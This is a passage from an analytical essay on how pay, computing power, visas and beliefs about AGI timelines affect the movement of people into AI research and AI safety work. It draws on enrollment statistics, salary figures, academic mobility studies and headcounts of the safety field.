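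Visas can't explain the 8.1% decline in undergraduate computing majors, because international undergraduate enrollment rose by 3.2% in fall 2025. KQED's *More Students Are Going to College. Affordability and Workforce Training Are Factors* reports that Matthew Holsapple, the Clearinghouse's research director, named tech layoffs and the rise of AI as influences on students, along with the drop in international enrollment.

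Visa problems continued into 2026. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports a 15% fall in international graduate students. Of more than 800 colleges that answered the same survey, 88% blamed the visa application process for falling enrollment and 70% blamed travel restrictions (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities*). The government has also proposed charging colleges $70,000 for each foreign graduate who stays to work temporarily. A student from India who decides against an American master's degree for that reason may still study AI in another country.

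Doctoral enrollment is the most relevant to AI research and the hardest to interpret. The number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15.0% in 2025 at the departments in the Taulbee survey. The number of new full-time doctoral students fell by 9.9% across science, engineering and health, so much of the drop was not specific to computing. Students on temporary visas account for about three-quarters of that general decline. Funding probably explains part of the rest, because professors pay many doctoral students from research grants. *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025), from the American Institute of Physics, estimates that first-year graduate enrollment in physics fell by 7–9%. Over half of the programs that had planned a smaller class cited lost or uncertain federal funding, which reduces the number of places regardless of what applicants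 think about AI.

That leaves a gap of about five percentage points between computer science and the average doctoral field. Belief in short timelines could explain some of it, since that belief should have the most effect on decisions about a five-year degree. But AI companies also compete for the same people, and a student who takes a job at one may care only about the salary. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, notes that total doctoral enrollment in these fields reached a record 315,100 in 2025. Doctoral students who had already started were not leaving in large numbers.

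### Radiologists and the forecast of 2016

Computer science students have faced gloomy forecasts and a poor job market at the same time. Medical students considering radiology heard a gloomy forecast in 2016, when hospitals were still hiring radiologists, so any who avoided the field because of AI were responding to an expectation rather than a shortage of jobs. That year Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

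Many medical students have said that AI made them less likely to choose radiology. Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty*, surveyed 322 students. Only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. Of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, one in six said they had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. In Britain, Sit and colleagues (2020), in *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, found that 49% of 484 students were less likely to consider radiology because of AI. That figure overstates the possible loss of radiologists, because most medical students would never have entered the field but could still say that AI had made it less appealing.

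The predicted shortage of applicants did not occur. American interest in radiology fell in the early 2010s, when new radiologists had trouble finding jobs, and recovered later in the decade as hiring improved, even though warnings about AI increased. In Britain, the number of applicants per training place rose sharply in the years after the survey, though competition grew in other specialties too. Because training places are limited, they could have stayed full even if AI had put off some good candidates. But applications followed the job market more closely than they followed the forecast.

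Radiology jobs did not disappear either. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. One reason is that radiologists spend only about 36% of their time reading scans, according to a study Mousa cites. If AI halved that time, they could do the same work in 82% of the hours, and a 22% increase in work would be enough to keep them all employed. Hospitals have been ordering more scans, and regulators and insurers have been slow to accept readings made without a doctor.

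Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. For a student choosing a specialty, the timing was what mattered. Someone who began a five-year radiology residency in 2016 would have finished in 2021, by which time AI was supposed to be better at the job, and entered a profession short of people.

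## Pay gaps and moves between universities, companies and nonprofits

Someone who can already train large AI models may be able to change employers within weeks, whereas a student who picks a major waits years for the pay it leads to. Pay gaps between employers are also much larger than those between college majors. Pay could therefore explain many moves by experienced researchers that look like responses to short timelines.

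### What each kind of employer pays

A postdoc in AI earns around $50,000 a year and an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab around $1 million, while a few stars earn over $30 million. These are ballpark estimates from *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The postdoc figure comes from National Science Foundation data, the figure for ordinary lab researchers from pay at two OpenAI grades on Levels.fyi, where employees report their pay, and the figure for stars from news reports. Tenure-track professors earn more than postdocs but far less than lab researchers.

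Much of what labs pay is stock. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). After inflation, that is about six times the average at Google when it went public in the early 2000s. Employees also receive salaries, which start at over $200,000 for many roles. The stock totals about $6 billion, nearly half of OpenAI's revenue. Most employees probably received less than the average. If 100 top researchers received $20 million each, for example, the other 3,900 people would have averaged about $1.03 million.

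The largest sums are reported offers, and it is unclear how many people received or accepted them. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, reports that Meta offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years, with over $100 million in the first year for a few. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but other reports disputed that the offers included such bonuses. Median pay for Meta's ordinary research scientists was about $400,000.

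Safety nonprofits pay well by university standards. An older METR advertisement for research scientists gave a range of $158,000 to $365,000. A more recent one, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, gives a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with much more possible for exceptional people. METR (2026) listed a job with that title on March 10, and by August its highest advertised salary was $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story. At the AI lab OpenAI, the salary of the head of preparedness, who leads work on severe risks, is about $550,000, according to Fortune (2025).

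| Job | Pay per year, unless stated | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI postdoc | About $50,000 | May 2026 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Researcher at METR | $250,000–$450,000 base | 2026 | Advertised by METR |
| Highest-paid opening at METR | Up to $503,000 | August 2026 | Advertised, according to 金融界 |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | About $550,000 | December 2025 | Advertised, according to Fortune |
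| Research scientist, Meta | $305,000–$581,000 | July 2025 | Reported range, Lutz |
| Ordinary researcher, frontier lab | About $1 million | May 2026 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Average OpenAI employee | $1.5 million in stock, plus salary | 2025 | Reported average, Fore |
| Star researcher, frontier lab | Over $30 million | May 2026 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Meta's highest offers | Up to $300 million over four years | July 2025 | Reported offers, Lutz |

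Some of these figures are base salaries and others include stock, so comparing two rows can be misleading. Lutz notes that stock and bonuses can double or triple the base pay of Meta's engineers. Total pay for a researcher might therefore differ widely between METR and Meta, even though METR's advertised range looks close to Meta's range for research scientists.

### Why a few researchers earn so much

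Epoch AI doubts that someone who earns thirty times as much as a colleague must be thirty times as good. It attributes much of the gap to the "superstar effect", economist Sherwin Rosen's term for how small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay. This happens when one person's work can reach a huge market and several lesser workers can't replace the best one. The effect is strong among actors, whose 90th-percentile earnings are 4.2 times the median, and weak among truck drivers, for whom the ratio is 1.4.

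ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and one improvement to a model can reach all of them. Suppose a product earns $20 billion a year, and one researcher could raise that by 1% and another by 1.1%. The second researcher is only 10% better but would bring in $20 million more a year.

A company could still avoid paying that premium if two cheaper people could do the star's job. Epoch AI thinks they often can't, because labs have too little computing power to test every idea and so need people who know which experiments to run. In its example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them, and a star gets insights from three. A second very good researcher may get the same two insights as the first, so hiring more of them doesn't necessarily provide the third.

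Pay is also high because star researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Labs also see themselves as competing to automate much of human work, which could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. A company that thinks it is close to doing this will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of success.

Beliefs about AI timelines can move researchers who don't hold them. A professor who expects AGI in 2070 may leave for a higher salary at a lab, which the lab offers because its executives and investors expect AGI by 2030 and want to get there first. A survey of only the researchers' own timelines would miss this effect.

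Few people receive the very highest offers, so those offers can't explain most moves. But for a postdoc who earns $50,000, even an ordinary job at an AI lab would pay twenty times as much.

### The move to industry began before AGI seemed close

*The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, reported that the share of new AI doctorates going to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, an often-repeated figure. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, which uses Taulbee survey data, gives about 41% for 2011 and 71% for 2022.

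If the two series are comparable, about 20 points of the 50-point increase came by 2011. That was just before the boom in deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, and long before many researchers had short timelines. Even in 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2060. Belief in AGI within ten years therefore can't be the main reason for most of the increase.

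Graduates' preferences may not have changed much either. Suppose universities hire 100 new AI PhD graduates a year and the rest go to industry. If the number of graduates rises from 200 to 350, industry's share rises from 50% to 71%, even if they would all rather be professors. We would need to know how many graduates turned down a university job to tell whether industry is attracting people away from universities.

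Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), documented 221 AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities went on to found fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors, deep learning specialists and professors at top universities. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that students learned less about AI. If so, a company that hires a professor may also reduce the supply of skilled people a few years later. The study doesn't establish why the professors left.

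*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) is the most detailed study of who leaves academia. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues used the affiliations on 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020 to trace where researchers worked. To avoid counting internships and visits as moves, they assigned each person to the institution on most of that year's papers. Of the 60,701 researchers they could follow for at least five years, 89% stayed in universities and other non-industry institutions, 3% were always in industry, and 8% moved from academia to industry.

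AI researchers who moved from universities to industry were cited about three times as much as those who stayed, and they tended to move early in their careers. Prestigious universities were especially affected. Of the moves AI researchers made from the world's top five institutions to other employers, 25% were into industry. Some people moved from industry back to universities, but more went the other way, and the gap was growing.

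Jurowetzki and colleagues then estimated what made a move more likely in a given year. Academics who had published a deep learning paper that year were about 76% more likely to move than others of the same gender and career stage in the same field. But deep learning researchers also tended to be highly cited, and companies seemed to want highly cited people whatever they worked on. Adjusting for citations, number of papers and coauthors reduced the difference to 19%. Someone with twice as many total citations was about 31% more likely to move.

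The researchers had no salary data and acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell people who wanted more money from people who wanted better equipment. Deep learning specialists probably had more to gain than theorists in both pay and equipment. Some may have chosen deep learning because they already planned to work for a company.

Still, these moves took place by 2020, so they are a baseline for moves without widespread belief in short timelines. If a 2027 study found that well-cited deep learning researchers were leaving universities early in their careers, that alone would not be evidence that AGI forecasts had influenced them. The study would have to find more moves than higher pay and the usual pattern could explain, or different kinds of researchers moving.

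### Computing power as a reason to leave

A researcher who needs thousands of specialized chips may have to join a company regardless of the pay. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies' AI models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones in 2021. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, an amount no university can spend.

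Researchers' citations after they move to companies suggest that companies offer them something useful besides pay. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched researchers who moved with similar ones who stayed in academia. In the estimate that allowed the effect to change over time, those who moved rose about eight percentage points in the citation ranking relative to their matches. They then lost about 0.7 points a year, so the advantage took around a decade to disappear. A higher salary alone probably wouldn't make a researcher's papers more influential, but better equipment, data and colleagues might. Companies could also have hired people whose work was about to become influential, and matching on past citations can't rule that out.

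Beliefs about AI timelines and access to computing power can reinforce each other. Someone who thinks AGI will come from making current models larger has a strong reason to work where the largest models are. Someone who thinks it requires a new theory may be content with little computing power, so two researchers who expect AGI on the same date could value a lab's computing power very differently. Access to the best models is also one of the main arguments for safety researchers to join a lab.

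Giving academics more computing power without changing their pay could separate the two motives. If a government distributed time on a large cluster by lottery, and the winners were much less likely than those who lost to leave for industry over the next three years, lack of computing power must have been driving some departures. Asking entrants about their timelines before the lottery would show whether computing power mattered most to those who expected AGI soon.

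### What safety researchers give up

The pay that people give up for other features of a job, called the compensating differential, is hard to measure because the most able people can often get both higher pay and better conditions. Suppose one scientist can earn $120,000 at a company that keeps research secret or $100,000 at one that allows publication, and chooses the second. A less accomplished scientist has only one offer, $85,000 for secret research. The first scientist gave up $20,000 for the freedom to publish, but comparing the jobs the two scientists take would make that freedom seem to come with $15,000 more pay.

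Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing different offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing postdocs and had several job offers. Offers from employers that encouraged open science, for instance by allowing publication, paid about a quarter less than other offers to the same scientist. Many scientists were therefore giving up substantial pay for reasons unrelated to AGI.

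The gap appears to be much larger for a researcher who chooses a safety nonprofit over a frontier lab. The middle of METR's advertised range is $350,000, while an ordinary lab researcher makes about $1 million, so someone who could get either job would give up about $650,000 a year, or 65%, by choosing METR. METR's description of its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" may well be true, since the difference is mostly stock, which a nonprofit can't offer.

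This estimate is rough, since not everyone METR hires could get an offer from a frontier lab, and people with rare skills might get one far above $1 million. It is also a minimum for those who do give up the lab job, because someone who forgoes $650,000 a year to work at METR must value the other features of the job at least that much. Most researchers may value those features much less and so don't take the job.

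A lab may pay its safety and capabilities staff on the same scale, in which case a researcher can move between the two kinds of work without a pay cut. The $650,000 would then be the cost of independence from the company, and comparing nonprofit pay with lab pay would greatly overstate the cost of working on safety. Someone who is motivated by safety but also wants the money could join a lab's safety team.

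Short timelines reduce the total pay a person gives up by choosing a nonprofit over an AI lab. A gap of $650,000 a year that lasts indefinitely is worth $13 million today at a discount rate of 5%. If the median date for AGI is seven years away and the gap ends when AGI arrives, it is worth about $4.4 million. People who are worried about AI may also feel more urgency to prevent harm, which favors the nonprofit too. But if someone expects AGI to make the lab's shareholders extremely rich, short timelines can increase what they give up, because the stock could be worth far more than $4.4 million.

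Savings also matter, because a researcher who has already earned several million dollars at a lab may miss the next $650,000 less than a new graduate would. High pay could therefore delay moves into safety nonprofits and later make some of them possible. Beth Barnes moved from a lab to a nonprofit when she founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, but her move alone doesn't show how much money influenced the decision.

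### Why nonprofits with money still can't find people

In the Business Insider story that 金融界 summarizes, Barnes called talent the biggest bottleneck in AI safety research. METR had 35 staff and ideally wanted to be many times larger. Barnes said it could raise the money to expand, but there were too few suitable people.

A shortage of this kind usually means that an employer is paying too little for the people it wants. METR had already raised the bottom of its salary range by 58% and the top by 23% between the older advertisement and the recent one, but labs still offered ordinary researchers around twice its highest advertised salary. At $1 million each, a team of 175, five times METR's size in August, would cost $175 million a year. Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding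 wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That would pay for 36 researchers for one year at $1 million, or about 100 at $350,000. A nonprofit that can raise enough money to hire at today's nonprofit salaries may still be unable to match the labs.

There may also be too few skilled people to hire at any salary. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that not enough people have the skills to staff proposed outside audits of AI companies. A Massachusetts bill would require annual audits of companies' compliance with their safety practices and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills auditors would need, says very few people can answer the technical questions and the related ones about how companies govern themselves.

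If the number of qualified people is fixed in the short run, a nonprofit that raises pay will mostly attract them from other safety organizations and labs' safety teams. The field as a whole would grow only as people from other fields retrained, and earlier research on engineers suggests that higher pay takes several years to have its full effect. New laws could increase demand much faster. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin's publication, Transformer, that a bill she was working on with Representative Don Beyer would have the government do some of the auditing until outside organizations had enough capacity.

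Nonprofits may get more money. According to Stan's article, Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. That ties nonprofits' budgets to the same share prices that determine much of lab employees' pay. When lab stock rises, donors can give more and nonprofits can offer higher salaries, but potential recruits also have more to lose by leaving a lab. The pay gap may therefore stay wide even as both sides become richer.

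金融界 also mentions an open letter from July 2026 in which more than 1,300 frontier lab employees warned that AI might be advancing faster than people could control it. If 1% of them had joined METR, it would have grown by more than a third. The letter and the vacancies suggest that being worried isn't enough to make most lab employees leave. But the signatories may think they can do more good inside their companies, and some may not have the skills METR needs. METR could also have received thousands of applications from worried people and still found few it wanted to hire.

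### How to separate pay from timelines

The most direct test would be to ask researchers when they expect AGI, then have them choose between a frontier lab and a university that both pay $400,000 and offer the same access to computing power. If those with short timelines chose the lab more often, neither pay nor computing power could be the reason. Varying the salaries in other questions would also show how much extra pay it took to change their choices, as in the experiment with Swiss adolescents. Friends could still have influenced both the forecasts and the choices.

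Evidence from real job choices would be more convincing. A study could record people's timelines before they enter the job market and then record every offer they receive, much as Stern did with biologists' offers. It would need to include rejected offers, because a researcher who accepts $350,000 from METR may have had no better offer. If people with short timelines were more likely than others to turn down the larger offer, that would be strong evidence that beliefs move talent toward safety.

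Whether people choose cash now or stock later is also evidence about their timelines, but it is easy to misread. A hazard rate makes people value early pay more, which suggests that those with short timelines should prefer cash. But unlike other delayed pay, lab stock may depend on AGI for its value. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, so buying its shares is partly a bet that AI will soon improve itself.

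Suppose a researcher can take $1 million in cash or in stock worth the same today. If AGI arrives within four years, the stock will be worth five times as much, and otherwise it will lose half its value. Leaving aside risk and interest, the stock is better if the chance of AGI by then is above about 11%. At a 30% chance it is worth $1.85 million on average, and at 5% it is worth $725,000. A researcher with short timelines should then choose the stock, although the hazard rate alone would suggest taking the cash.

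Researchers who expect money to be worth little after AGI, or expect not to survive it, would do far better with cash than with stock in an AI company, because the stock would pay off only when the money was useless to them. So two people who both expect AGI by 2030 could sensibly make opposite choices. An experiment would have to ask both when people expect AGI and what they expect their money to be worth afterwards. It could also offer stock in an ordinary company, such as a supermarket chain, to separate views about AI from general patience and willingness to take risks.

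Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely frontier labs are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. An employee who chose cash over equity might therefore fear a crash and have no view about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

The timing of moves could also help separate the effects of pay and timelines, because pay and forecasts haven't always changed together. Meta made its largest offers in 2025, when well-known forecasters were pushing their AGI dates later, so pay would explain a surge of researchers into labs that year better than timelines would. Forecasts moved earlier again in early 2026. If departures from labs to safety nonprofits rose soon afterward while the pay gap stayed the same or widened, timelines would be the better explanation.

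Anthropic's stock market listing is another test. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and was public by the time Chen published the questions a month later. Companies usually bar employees from selling shares for some months after a listing. If many employees leave as soon as they can sell, money affected when they left, but it might not be why, since people who had wanted to join a nonprofit for years could finally afford to. Where they go would be more informative, though retirements and new companies would reveal little about timelines. If a large share took safety jobs at much lower pay, and those people had expected AGI sooner than the colleagues who stayed, their moves would be hard to explain by pay alone.

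## Headcounts and papers in AI safety

The number of people working on AI safety is rising, as would be expected if many researchers were turning down lab salaries or doctorates because they expected AGI soon. Estimates of the growth rate depend heavily on who counts as a safety worker.

### About 1,100 people in 2025

The most detailed count is in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). In 2022, he estimated that the equivalent of 300 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025, his estimates had risen to about 600 and 500.

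McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations, then made an "intuitive guess" at the number of full-time safety workers at each, based on its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The technical list has 70 organizations with 629 workers, or 604 excluding organizations that have closed. The largest are Britain's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31. The other list has 49 organizations with 500 workers.

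This count covers people at organizations known for safety work. It leaves out a university researcher who spends half the year on alignment and the other half testing language models on ordinary benchmarks. Readers pointed out that Chinese groups were missing and thought dozens of other organizations were too. A member of one Berkeley center said it had about 18 technical safety workers, not the 10 on the list. The list also overcounts in places. A researcher at a Cambridge center, which the list credits with 25 people, thought only about a quarter of its work concerned advanced AI. Another commenter noticed that McAleese keeps raising the estimates for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50–100% higher. For technical work, that would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 people.

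### How fast the field is growing

Going from 300 technical workers to 600 in three years takes growth of 26% a year, and going from 100 non-technical workers to 500 over the same period takes 71%. But the curves McAleese fitted to the data show annual growth of only 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

One reason for the difference is that the curves start in 2010 and include a decade of slow growth. Another is that McAleese used each organization's 2025 staff count for every year since it started. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. In the 2022 estimate, McAleese had instead assumed that organizations began with one person and grew steadily. The 30% figure also comes from a straight line, which has no single percentage growth rate. Adding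 50 people a year is 50% growth when the field has 100 people and 10% when it has 500.

The 2025 list is also longer than the 2022 one. The organizations on it that already existed in 2022, including those that have since closed, account for 386 technical workers. Growth from 386 to 604 is 16% a year, which is probably too low because many of these organizations have hired since 2022. The 26% rate is too high if the 2022 list missed organizations. The true rate for the listed technical organizations is probably between 16% and 26%.

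The 71% figure is much less believable. McAleese's table of non-technical organizations adds up to 489 people, 294 of whom work at organizations that existed by 2022. Either those organizations have almost tripled their staff since then, or the 2022 estimate of 100 missed many people. Taking the headcounts for both years from the 2025 table (294 and 489) gives growth of about 18% a year.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count in 2026. If technical staff kept growing by 16–26%, there would have been 700 to 760 of them by September.

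### Most of the new papers come from outside the field

The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of safety staff. In 2026 a small team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. The four classes were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. Safety papers rose about fifteenfold, from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, while McAleese's estimate of the number of technical safety staff doubled.

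To find out who was behind the safety papers, the team then used a program to search each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names from a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. A language model checked the matches to exclude passing mentions. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a listed organization or funder. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had one. The number of papers with a link rose by 145, while the number without one rose by 800.

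The search certainly missed some links, because the list of organizations is incomplete and some authors thank their mentors deep in an appendix. But it would have had to miss more than twice as many links as it found for half of the 2026 papers to have one. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from researchers who never joined the dedicated field. A professor can start a safety project with existing students and funding, as the academics Gates interviewed in 2022 seemed to recognize, and a count of safety organizations would not show that change.

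If each of the 804 papers without a link had four authors who each spent a tenth of a year on it, the total work would equal that of about 320 people working full-time for a year, over half of McAleese's technical total. The real figure could be much higher or lower, since nobody has measured how long the authors spent.

The classifier sorts papers by topic, so some of those authors may not think of their work as safety research. Of the 2,328 papers, 457 are about alignment training, which includes methods like RLHF, which critics regard as capabilities work. Another 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 34 are about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and 9 are about "control", which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. We would expect more papers on these subjects if fear of an AI takeover had drawn most of these authors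 in. However, the scarcity is partly because safety organizations often publish reports and blog posts instead of conference papers.

### How many people work on capabilities?

No one has reliable figures for how many people work on capabilities or on safety inside frontier labs, so the ratio between the two groups is uncertain. In March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The estimate put them at 3.4% of the companies' staff, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Six months earlier, McAleese had counted 25 at OpenAI, 15 of them technical. OpenAI may have hired some safety staff in between, but different definitions more likely explain most of the eightfold gap. For example, one count could include someone who removes abusive content from ChatGPT,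 while the other could exclude them.

OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, so one in 160 worked on safety by McAleese's count and one in 20 by the larger one. Not all the others work on capabilities, though. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the labs' open jobs in early March. Research made up 7% of OpenAI's openings and 12% of Anthropic's, while sales and related work made up 28% and 31%. If OpenAI's whole staff had the same mix, it would have 280 researchers. It probably has more, since the share of openings in sales had risen sharply over the previous year. Many engineers outside research also help make models more capable, for instance by designing chips.

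Headcounts are also difficult to compare across labs. Epoch AI looks for reports of permanent, full-time staff, but for Google it uses the main AI division. OpenAI's total includes support staff, while Google's may leave out people who do the same jobs for its AI division.

Even a complete staff list would leave some people hard to classify. MATS, a fellowship program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described two kinds of safety job at frontier labs. Researchers test new ideas, and engineers put those ideas into products. The engineers work on both safety and usefulness, because they must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs mostly fill these engineering jobs from their existing staff, so people can move into safety work without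 changing employer.

Growth rates are a little easier to compare than totals. OpenAI grew about 78% a year for four years, from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and reached roughly 4,000 later that year. Those figures include salespeople, but the number of machine learning papers has also grown quickly, doubling roughly every two years, or 41% a year. Dedicated safety organizations have grown 16–26% a year, so they have probably been falling behind. However, safety's share of accepted papers at the three conferences rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026. The dedicated field may therefore have become a smaller part of AI while safety became a more common topic outside it.

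### Where the fellows go

The training program MATS has had 446 fellows in four years and says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Around 10% have cofounded startups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behavior. An independent researcher looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine programs and also found that roughly 80% were in AI safety. About 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. The researcher produced these figures quickly, without a formal definition of safety work, and warned readers to treat them as a rough guide.

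Alumni surveys probably make the programs look more successful than they are. MATS got 123 responses to a survey in 2025 and cautions that people who are engaged or doing well were more likely to answer. When it asked how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

An attendee at the February 2026 summit of safety leaders complained that most fellowships serve as internships for the labs. That fairly describes Anthropic's program. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on safety. If 120 fellows had finished, at least 42 would have joined, about as many as McAleese counted on Anthropic's technical safety staff in 2025.

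The description fits MATS less well. In the comments on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Holly Elmore argued that recruiting people for Anthropic is bad, so money spent on developing talent could do net harm. Michael Dickens replied that 80% of MATS alumni worked on safety, 10% worked on capabilities, and 27% worked at AI companies. Even if everyone in capabilities was at an AI company, at least 17% of alumni were at one doing something else, presumably mostly safety work. Elmore would object to many of those jobs too, while someone who thinks labs need good safety teams would count them as successes.

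Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, acknowledged a real concern that programs might encourage people who end up advancing capabilities. One defense is that each recruit matters more in safety because the field is smaller. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and a program sends 500 people into each field. Safety grows by 50% and capabilities by only 5%, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10 to 7.

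A better ratio doesn't by itself mean less danger, because the 500 capabilities recruits could bring AGI closer. If AGI is ten years away and the speed of progress toward it is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, the extra 5% would bring it forward by about six months. Safety researchers would still get more done, since 1,500 people working for 9.5 years do 43% more than 1,000 people working for ten. The program would break even if it sent ten people into capabilities for each one it sent into safety, and the figures Dickens cites are eight into safety for each one into capabilities. This calculation assumes that safety work doesn't itself speed up AI. Some critics contend that it does, which would weaken the case for the programs.

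None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done without a fellowship. Someone already determined to work on safety might have found a job in the field anyway. MATS could investigate this with its own records, because its mentors rank applicants and put the next-best ones on a waiting list. For each of its roughly 100 mentors, it could compare the last applicant the mentor accepted with the highest-ranked one the mentor didn't accept, and see where both were working two years later. If the accepted applicants were no more likely to be working in safety, the program would mostly be choosing people who were going there anyway. If MATS also asked all of them for their timelines when they applied, it could see whether people who expected AGI soon kept trying after a rejection.

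### Did short timelines cause the growth?

If people entered safety because their timelines had shortened, growth should have followed shifts in forecasts. The table compares the dates of both. Its staff figures count the 604 technical workers on McAleese's 2025 list by the year their organization started.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of accepted papers | 2025 technical staff of organizations that started that year |
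|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | — | — | 114 |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 20 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 110 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 117 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 136 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 83 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 24 (to September) |
| 2026 | 999 (two conferences) | 8.3% | — |

Dedicated AI safety organizations that started in 2021 and 2022 employ 38% of the technical staff, and nearly all of them started before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. AI researchers' forecasts had barely changed between 2016 and 2022. So neither ChatGPT nor a general change of opinion about timelines can explain why Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS all started in 2021.

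But the founders may have had much shorter timelines than the average researcher. A person can also hold a belief for years before contacts or money make it possible to act on it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives several examples. Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but didn't know anyone was working on making it go well until he met some of them in college. The founder of Apollo Research was given a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI in 2015 and trained for safety work from then on. He began research on the side in 2022 with a personal grant, which he says left him with "no excuse anymore", then went through MATS and started Apollo in 2023.

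Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research had assumed that superintelligence wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. He joined a safety reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there, and grew more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models improved. It would be hard even for Kaufman to separate the influence of his friends from that of the models' progress.

Coefficient Giving also surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks in 2023 or seemed likely to. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 60% named at least one program or organization that Coefficient Giving's team was funding. The 60% figure may be too high, because the team found some respondents through those same organizations and people may have been inclined to credit the funder running the survey. The answers don't rule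 out timelines as a cause, since university groups are one place where students hear that AGI may be close.

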